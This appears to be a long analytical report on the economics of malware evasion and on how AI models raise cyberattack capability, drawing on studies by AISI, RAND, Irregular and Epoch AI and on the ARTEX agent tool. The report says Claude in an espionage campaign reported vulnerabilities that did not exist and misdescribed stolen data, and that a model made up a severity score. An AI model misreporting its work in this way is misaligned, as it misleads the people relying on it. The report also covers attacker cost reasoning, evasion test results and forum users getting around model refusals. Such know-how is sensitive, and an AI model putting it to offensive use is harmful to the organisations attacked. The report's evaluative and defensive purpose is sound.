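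The price of a variant matters more when variants make up a large share of an attack's cost, as they can in mass attacks. Around 2010, pay-per-install services charged 10 to 18 cents per infected computer in the most expensive countries. A separate model-written program for each victim, at $0.41, would have cost two to four times as much as the infection itself. Attackers can also save money by reusing variants. A $5 variant that lasts for ten attempts costs $0.50 per attempt, the same as the model's variant in the example.

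A better disguise raises the success rate only if it gets past the defense that was stopping the attacks. If most attempts fail because nobody opens the attachment, or because EDR software stops the malware once it runs, changing the file's appearance leaves the rate at 1%.

Variation can also be profitable because it delays detection, but the value of a delay depends on how the attacker makes money. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that a botnet earned its operator at most 50 cents per computer per year. At that rate, a variant that kept a botnet of 20,000 computers running for another week would be worth up to about $190, so the operator would buy it at either $5 or $0.50. An intruder who needs three more hours to copy a company's files may gain far more from a short delay, but gains little from another week after copying them.

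### Why many possible attacks do not pay

To break even, an attacker must gain at least the cost per success from the average victim. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals can sustain an attack only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the average cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. In the example, a model that writes variants for $0.50 makes it profitable to attack victims worth between $9,550 and $10,000. Doubling the success rate would make it profitable to attack those worth between $5,000 and $10,000.

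Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm partly because few attacks are scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. Mass phishing is scalable, but an attack that requires research on each victim is not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from pets' names. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost an attacker far more than it would earn. Generating a new malware file for each victim doesn't reduce the research this kind of attack requires.

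The attacker also has to pick out the few people worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. He has to find some visible trait, such as an occupation or address, that is much more common among profitable targets than among other people:

required ratio ≈ needed success rate ÷ share of profitable targets = (1 ÷ 20) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 500

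For comparison, Herley cites mammograms, which correctly flag about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. If cheaper variants cut the attacker's total cost by 4.5%, as in the example, he could accept slightly fewer successes but would still need a ratio of about 478.

Even a successful theft may earn nothing, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recover. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the shortage of mules limits this business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. If so, a better-disguised password stealer would mostly collect passwords the thief could not use.

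Most of Herley's figures date from around 2010. Ransomware has since made it easier to turn access into money, because victims send cryptocurrency directly to the criminals. For a ransomware group, getting into a network and staying there long enough to carry out the attack may now be harder than collecting the money, which would make evasion more valuable.

### What one ransomware group spent

Leaked records from Conti, a ransomware group, give some idea of how much a large criminal business spends on disguising files. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the group's accounts from Bitcoin records and 168,000 internal chat messages. It traces $77.9 million in income, much of which went to affiliates who carried out attacks, and $31.2 million in expenses. Salaries made up at least $21.9 million, or 70%, of the expenses. Reimbursements for tools and services came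 to $3.8 million, though another $5.4 million went to addresses used for both salaries and reimbursements.

Trickbot, a group closely connected to Conti, employed "crypters" to hide its malware from antivirus software, and Conti had a manager in charge of them. Another Conti manager's list of budgeted salaries averages about $1,800 per person per month. At that rate, five people (an invented number) working only on crypting for the 20 months covered by the chats would have cost about $180,000, or 0.6% of Conti's recorded expenses.

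Disguising malware can be essential even if it is cheap. Without it, many more of Conti's attacks might have failed. Conti's job advertisements asked for people who could get past particular security products, and the US government sought information on the manager of the crypters as part of a $10 million reward offer. But Conti already had these workers, so replacing them with a model would have saved it very little. The model would have had to do the job better than they did to make a real difference.

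### How Google DeepMind looks for bottlenecks

A small expense can therefore be a poor guide to where AI might help an attacker. The 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues looks for stages of an attack that are slow, expensive or difficult, and asks whether AI could make them much cheaper. It has four steps:

1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as incident databases and expert advice. It chose types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI.
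2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack by considering the time, effort and knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.
3. Design tests of whether a model can get through those bottlenecks. The team and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of attacks.

The analysis lists five bottlenecks for malware: writing it, delivering it, keeping it on the computer, communicating with it and evading detection. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to help with evasion by generating polymorphic and metamorphic variants. But crypters had already made it cheap to evade signatures, so the remaining bottleneck was mostly behavioral detection. The third step allows for this because it compares a model with what people or non-AI tools can do, and an evaluator could include a crypter among those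 tools.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40% of the challenges that involved hiding an operation and 30% of those that involved developing malware, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting software flaws. They think it did better at hiding operations partly because those tasks needed fewer exact steps in a row.

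The evasion tests also showed how much it helps to know how the defense works. In one, the model had to encrypt a large file system without alerting software that monitored running programs. It succeeded 44% of the time when it could see how the detection worked and 10% when it could not. When it had to search the files instead, it succeeded 50% of the time with that information and 5% without it. Because the model had to change what its program did, these results are better evidence about behavioral detection than a count of new-looking files would be.

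The published results are solve rates, which don't fit directly into the cost formula. We can't tell from a 40% solve rate on a set of challenges how many dollars an attacker would save per attempt, or how much more often a real attack would succeed. The rates are also out of date, since much stronger models have appeared since early 2025.

### AI on criminal forums

If model-written variants gave ordinary criminals a large advantage, some would probably be selling them or boasting about them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched underground forums for evidence of this. They collected nearly 98,000 threads with AI-related terms from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely analyzed about 3,200 of them. They later extended the study to 10 July 2026.

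Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model making remote-control malware harder to detect. Forum users still mostly relied on ready-made scripts. When one posted a tutorial on using a model to get a known crypter past an antivirus program, another replied that security analysts would have an easy life if this was the next generation of malware. An earlier analysis of 160 threads, which Hughes and colleagues summarize, also found little successful use of AI products made for crime.

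Safeguards also made models harder to misuse. By late 2024, users complained that ways around a model's refusals were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Older open-weight models avoided this problem, but they were slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can discourage large-scale misuse even when a determined person can get around them.

In early 2026 forum users adopted Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help but could not make money from it. This fits Herley's argument that the hard part often comes after the technical work. It also suggests that a tool available to every competitor may not raise anyone's profits for long.

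Variation did seem useful to people who ran fake social media accounts, romance scams and spam websites. They were already trying to make automated activity look human, and they adopted models to help. Platforms look for repetitive patterns in such activity, so varying it can directly help scammers avoid detection.

The study covered only forums that anyone could join, and a skilled group with a working method might keep it private. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would probably have led to products or services for sale on the forums. That is plausible for small-time criminals who trade with one another, but less so for a group like Conti, which had its own staff and could profit from a method without selling it.

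### How cheap variants could matter more

The example leaves out the risk of arrest, which could be the largest cost of buying a crypter. Suppose each purchase carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid being arrested. The risk then adds $50 to the cost of each attempt, ten times the price of the variant, and raises the cost per success to $15,000. If he could make variants for $0.50 on his own computer and avoid the risk, each success would cost $9,550, or 36% less.

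These numbers are invented, but the AVCheck seizure shows that the risk is real. It is less clear how much criminals care about it, since Conti's workers sent a large part of their salaries to cryptocurrency exchanges that check customers' identities. An attacker who stops buying crypters may still depend on other people for stolen passwords, servers or money laundering. If he uses a hosted model instead of his own, he still depends on a supplier, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to monitor criminals.

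The formula also shows why help for unskilled attackers could matter so much. Someone who cannot produce a working disguise may have almost no chance of success, so their cost per success is enormous. Even modest help could make an attack worth its cost. There was little sign of this on the forums by July 2026, and beginners with money could already buy a crypter. But forum posts may lag behind what models can do, and the study of novices by Sperisen and colleagues suggests that models do help them.

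Poorly defended organizations have the most to lose. Suppose one target in ten has only a signature scanner, and attacks on these targets succeed 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the rest. The average is still 1%. If better variants doubled the success rate only against these weak targets, the average would rise to 1.55% and the attacker's cost per success would fall from $10,000 to about $6,450.

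An attacker who could identify the weak targets and attack only those would pay much less for each success, about $1,820 before the improvement and $910 after it. A small business worth $1,500 to the attacker would then become worth attacking. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about cheap variants, because an average across all targets could hide most of the harm. But it depends on the model's variants getting past these scanners more often than a crypter's would.

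### What variants cost defenders

Many new variants can be expensive for defenders even if they gain the attacker nothing. Suppose a security company receives 1,000 new malicious files, and an analyst who costs $60 an hour needs one hour for each group of similar files. If clustering software sorts them all into ten groups, the work costs $600. If it sorts only 100 files into ten groups and leaves 900 ungrouped, about the share that Hortea and colleagues saw for some program parts, the analyst must examine 910 items, which costs $54,600. The attacker would have spent $730 on the files, at $0.73 each.

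The company would have good reason not to do all that work, because in the same study a few signatures still caught every copy. An analyst who found such a signature after examining ten files would have spent $600 and could then use the signature to identify the rest. The cost becomes serious if the files share no such feature, or if finding one takes so long that attacks succeed in the meantime.

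Defenders can use AI to reduce this work too. If a model read each of the 900 ungrouped files for $1 and passed 5% of them to the analyst, those files would cost $3,600 instead of $54,000. The saving would depend on how often the model made mistakes, and some attackers already put text in their files to mislead such models. Defenders can also train detectors on variants they generate themselves, as Unit 42 did. Rodriguez and colleagues list further uses, such as finding flaws in software, summarizing incidents and responding to them faster.

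Spam shows how much more defenders can spend than attackers earn. According to Anderson and colleagues, the botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion to prevent spam. They put annual spending on antivirus software at $3.4 billion and the cost to users of cleaning up infected computers at about $10 billion. They stressed that many of these figures are extremely rough.

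A 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same. New kinds of computer crime cost the average person tens of cents a year, but defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind online crime cost tens of dollars. In a presentation, Clayton (2020), who worked on both studies, put the cost of defense at about $100 per person. By either estimate, an attacker's profit is a poor measure of what an attack costs everyone else.

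Both studies recommended spending less on protection such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $400 million a year on law enforcement against cybercrime, less than an eighth of what it spent on antivirus software. They also warned that inflated counts of attackers and malware types had led some police forces to think the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, even though a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. Police could make that mistake more often now that one gang can easily produce thousands of variants that appear unrelated.

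## What AI systems add beyond code variation, and how uplift was measured, 2025 and 2026

A mutation engine only disguised a virus that somebody had already written, but current AI systems can do some of the attacker's own work. They can find a vulnerability (a mistake in a program that lets people do something the program should prevent) and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. They can also carry out a long series of steps, checking the result of each before choosing the next.

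These abilities can raise the chance of success in the cost formula. Counting new-looking files would not measure that increase, so researchers have to test whole attacks to measure this kind of uplift.

### A trial with 157 people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and prove it by retrieving hidden text. The challenges included three chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. Half of the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

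On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced differences of that size.

In a trial this small, a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Suppose each group had 39 novices, and 38% finished with AI and 20% without it (invented numbers that give the same 18-point gap). The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 38 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 18 points, the trial would have needed about 96 novices in each group, which is more people than took part in the whole trial.

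The harder chains were even less useful for measuring uplift, because almost nobody in either group completed them. AI might have helped people through the first half of a chain without affecting the completion rate. Novices did gain the most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every task.

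Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Because the figures leave out people who didn't finish, they understate how much time AI saved if it allowed some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up.

Refusals reduced the benefit of AI access. Half of the participants with access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

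### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

| | Trial | Retest |
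|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with a chatbot | An AI agent with minimal supervision |
| Models | The leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time on the harder challenges | Up to eight hours | Under an hour each |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Result | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | The agent solved every challenge |

The later study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. A person using a chatbot has to understand the answer, type in the command, notice that it failed and describe the failure accurately enough to get better advice. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps. An agent runs the command itself and reads the error message, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. The two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. That would require testing the older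 models as agents or the newer ones as chatbots.

The retest included no novices, so it measured what the agent could do, which is not quite the same as uplift. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This seems likely, but a novice attacking a real company would also have to pick the target and make money from the attack, without the guarantee of a way in that a practice system provides.

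In one observed case, an AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues infer that if a company only partly cleans up after an intrusion, an agent may be able to break in again faster and more cheaply than tests on fresh systems would suggest.

Neither study had anyone defending the systems. Tests with active defenders are much more complicated and expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. There was also less need for them in 2025, when most participants still failed against passive systems. But an attacker has little reason to hide when there is no defender, so these studies provide almost no evidence on whether AI helps people disguise malware. They also don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

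### How long a task a model can complete

AISI tracks the abilities of models working alone with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the longest security tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It calculates the time horizon from the model's success rates on the tasks.

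AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks like those tested, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A doubling time can be converted into growth per year:

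growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

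The Lyptus figures come from a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, a research organization, measures time horizons in software engineering. The groups used different tasks, and Lyptus required 50% reliability instead of 80%, but all found doubling times under six months for recent models.

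Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Yet Mythos Preview, announced about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at these tasks, but that would explain only part of the difference.

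AISI did not know whether the two models had started a faster trend. Six long tasks are too few to measure the trend, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, the test cannot measure how much better the next models are. AISI already had to limit the number of tokens the models could use, because without the limit their success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

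Results under that token limit also understate what the models could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The first two represented small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to a machine inside. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones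 in three of ten.

AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps for five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

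Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies a success rate on this range of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. These results come from only one network, however well its designers protected it.

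Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that success rates on its own hard challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. But these challenges were self-contained puzzles. On realistic networks, models still lost track of what they had learned, drifted from the goal, and failed to change course when something didn't work. Irregular was reluctant to assume these weaknesses would last. About a year later, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

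A 15-hour attack would also give most companies little time to react. Mandiant reported that the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days in 2025. Real defenders might catch an AI agent sooner than that, because an agent that tries many things in quick succession may be easier to notice than a careful person.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. The NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk for all organizations.

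### Better attacks without better evasion

Irregular's tests of the same generation of models are the best available evidence on whether this progress is related to disguise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of short challenge.

| Kind of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
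| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was hardly any better at evasion than the older one, but it solved Zero Energy in every completed run, which the older model never did. Its success on that network probably did not come from a greater ability to avoid detection. The evasion score covers one company's private set of challenges, and another set might have shown an improvement. Even so, an evaluator who had looked only at evasion would have missed one of the largest advances of the year.

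Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, since Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the two organizations may have set different standards.

### How soon the same abilities become freely available

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The public versions are supposed to refuse or block much of this activity, so the results show what an attacker could do with the underlying model, for instance after stealing it or getting around the safeguards.

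Open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw, are a more likely route. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on its short security tasks and as well as the older Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges. That put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. Lyptus had separately estimated a gap of 5.7 months.

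Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. So by June, people could download a model about as capable as Opus 4.6 at short tasks, though the comparison with Opus 4.5 suggests it was less reliable over a whole attack. If the gap stayed the same, then sometime between March and June 2027 an open-weight model would match the GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested in November 2026. But the gap may change, and a model this large might be expensive to run.

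### A criminal exploit for an unknown flaw

Tests like these don't show what criminals do with the models. In May 2026 Google said it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use this one widely. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

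The flaw was in a popular program for managing computers through a web page. It let an intruder who had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. The cause was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Automatic testing tools tend to miss such errors because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. A language model can detect them by checking whether one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another.

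Google had high confidence that a model was involved because the exploit contained long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google didn't think the model was its own, Gemini. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked for the code. The difference matters because finding an unknown flaw is usually a rarer skill than writing the exploit.

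If Google is right about both, this is a clearer case of uplift than any of the AI-disguised malware in its reports, because no mutation engine or crypter could have given the criminals a new way in. But they might have been able to buy an exploit from someone else, and nobody knows how much they would have gained from this one because they never got to use it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

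In late 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious use of AI, in which a group it called GTG-1002 had built a system around Claude to run an espionage campaign. According to Irregular's summary in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the model helped gather information, develop exploits, plan how to move through networks, and handle the stolen data. People chose the targets, checked the results, and made the main decisions. The checks were needed because Claude sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

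*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus research, says that the group automated 80 to 90% of its operations. If that is a share of working time, a simple calculation gives the most the group could have gained in output from the same number of people:

maximum increase in output = 1 ÷ share of work still done by people

Automating 80% of the work would allow at most five times as many intrusions, and automating 90% would allow at most ten times as many. The real gain would be smaller because checking the model's output for mistakes takes time, and people would not have done some of the automated work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues would call this throughput uplift. Irregular likewise describes the system as making a skilled team more effective, so the case provides little evidence about how much AI helps beginners.

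Irregular concluded that models could not run a campaign by themselves. After Zero Energy, the technical part of that conclusion looks out of date, though people may still be needed to decide whom to attack and what is worth stealing.

### ARTEX and the spread of agent tools

GTG-1002 had to build its own system, but by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download ARTEX, a harness program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it working toward a goal. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. A user enters a target, and ARTEX picks the tools and runs them.

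ARTEX's developer took the code off GitHub on 8 October 2026. By then, security companies had linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. But someone published an English translation the same day, and that translation had over 6,900 copies on GitHub by 24 November. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it.

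The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the tool, exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the developer removed the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count.

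For comparison, the highest count of viruses built with the Mutation Engine is 33, though the two numbers measure different things. One console could have been used for hundreds of intrusions, while another might belong to a student who tried ARTEX briefly and deleted it. The median console was reachable for only eight days, and many belonged to researchers and professional testers. The count included a console again if it moved to a new address, and it could have missed any that users had hidden from the internet. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that in an earlier count of more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth appeared alongside other malicious tools. That is better evidence of bad intent, but it still doesn't measure the number of victims.

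Even so, the difference in uptake is probably real, and the history of the Mutation Engine suggests two reasons for it. Unlike the engine, ARTEX requires very little skill, and it runs on the attacker's server, so it leaves no copy on the victim's computer for a scanner to recognize. A third reason, unrelated to AI, is that programs are far easier to share now than they were on the bulletin boards of 1992.

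Defenders can still recognize ARTEX, partly by an old method. Every version, even the renamed ones, shows the same small icon in the browser tab, and the researchers used it to find the consoles. The icon is in effect a signature for the attacker's server, though a user could easily change it. Lists of known addresses also go out of date because the agents replace blocked addresses within minutes. The agents' behavior changes less. For example, they may try passwords at exactly regular intervals, which a person would not do.

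The evidence on ARTEX includes confirmed attacks as well as consoles. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining high-level access, according to ABC News. Meyers said that the tool exploits the same kinds of flaws that people have exploited for years, but faster and against more targets, and that defenders know how to protect against them. He works for a company that sells such protection, but his description fits what Google's chief analyst said about autonomous attacks in November.

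### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

ARTEX exploits known flaws. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 raised the possibility that AI could also find many new ones. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

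In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examines the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

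Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI attributed this partly to early tests that were too easy to show a difference, and partly to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it in the first place.

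Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code people had already checked heavily, including with other AI tools. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This suggests that those tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find, at least in that program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but the model did not find entirely new types of flaw there either.

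Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves work for people who would otherwise have to check each report by hand. The decrypted virus body similarly spared antivirus researchers many false alarms.

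### Finding and fixing flaws before attackers do

The software's own developers did most of this searching, so the ability helped defenders first. Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies with early access, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to repair them automatically. Both companies sell AI security products, but the rise in published vulnerabilities can be confirmed without relying on their claims.

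Finding a flaw protects users only after the developer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install each fix, and attackers need 20 days from the fix's release to write a working exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, even with no new flaws in the software. If the company also uses AI to test and install fixes in five days, its exposure falls to four days. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

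Unlike a signature, a fix stops every exploit for the flaw it repairs, no matter how an attacker rewrites the code. The attacker then has to find another flaw or steal a password. But old equipment and small organizations without technical staff may go for months without an update, and some devices never get one. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

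## How an uplift evaluation can separate novelty from operational advantage

A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can perform a task an attacker might want. Whether attacks become more common or more harmful depends on who uses the model, what they used before, and how defenders respond. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, argued in 2025 that evaluations usually stopped at the score, and that many papers treated high scores as direct evidence of risk.

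### From capability to risk

A risk assessment usually has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. In an uplift evaluation, choosing which ability to test identifies the hazard. The test score helps estimate the frequency, but the frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill, or gets past defenses at least as well as what they already use. The consequences depend on who those attackers are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

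Research on adversarial examples shows that a demonstrated ability may matter little in practice. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as photographs with slightly altered pixels, that make a neural network give a wrong answer. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on adversarial examples in image classification. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of anyone using the mathematical methods from this research to harm a system in real use. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

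Lukošiūtė and Swanda also assessed chatbots as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. Three leading models of the time were willing to answer 90 to 99% of them, and answered 33 to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate, because the chatbots mostly sped up known techniques and helped only people who already had some technical knowledge. Someone who saw only the percentages might have called the risk high.

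"Moderate" was a judgment, since they had no data on how many attackers used chatbots this way or what those attackers gained. It also applied only to chatbots, and they warned that a freely available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack would be considerably more dangerous.

They acknowledged the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. Later events strengthened this objection. In early 2025, agents often took great skill to set up, so there was good reason to expect that few attackers would adopt them. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download ARTEX. Evaluators therefore have to test some abilities before there is any sign that attackers are using them, but they can do so without presenting the score as a measure of risk.

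### What AI developers count as serious uplift

The large AI developers have defined the level of cyber capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two such levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can attack well-protected systems by itself, using unknown flaws or new methods. OpenAI assigned the "Critical" level to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

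OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the 2025 definition of "Critical" when it judged Astra in September.

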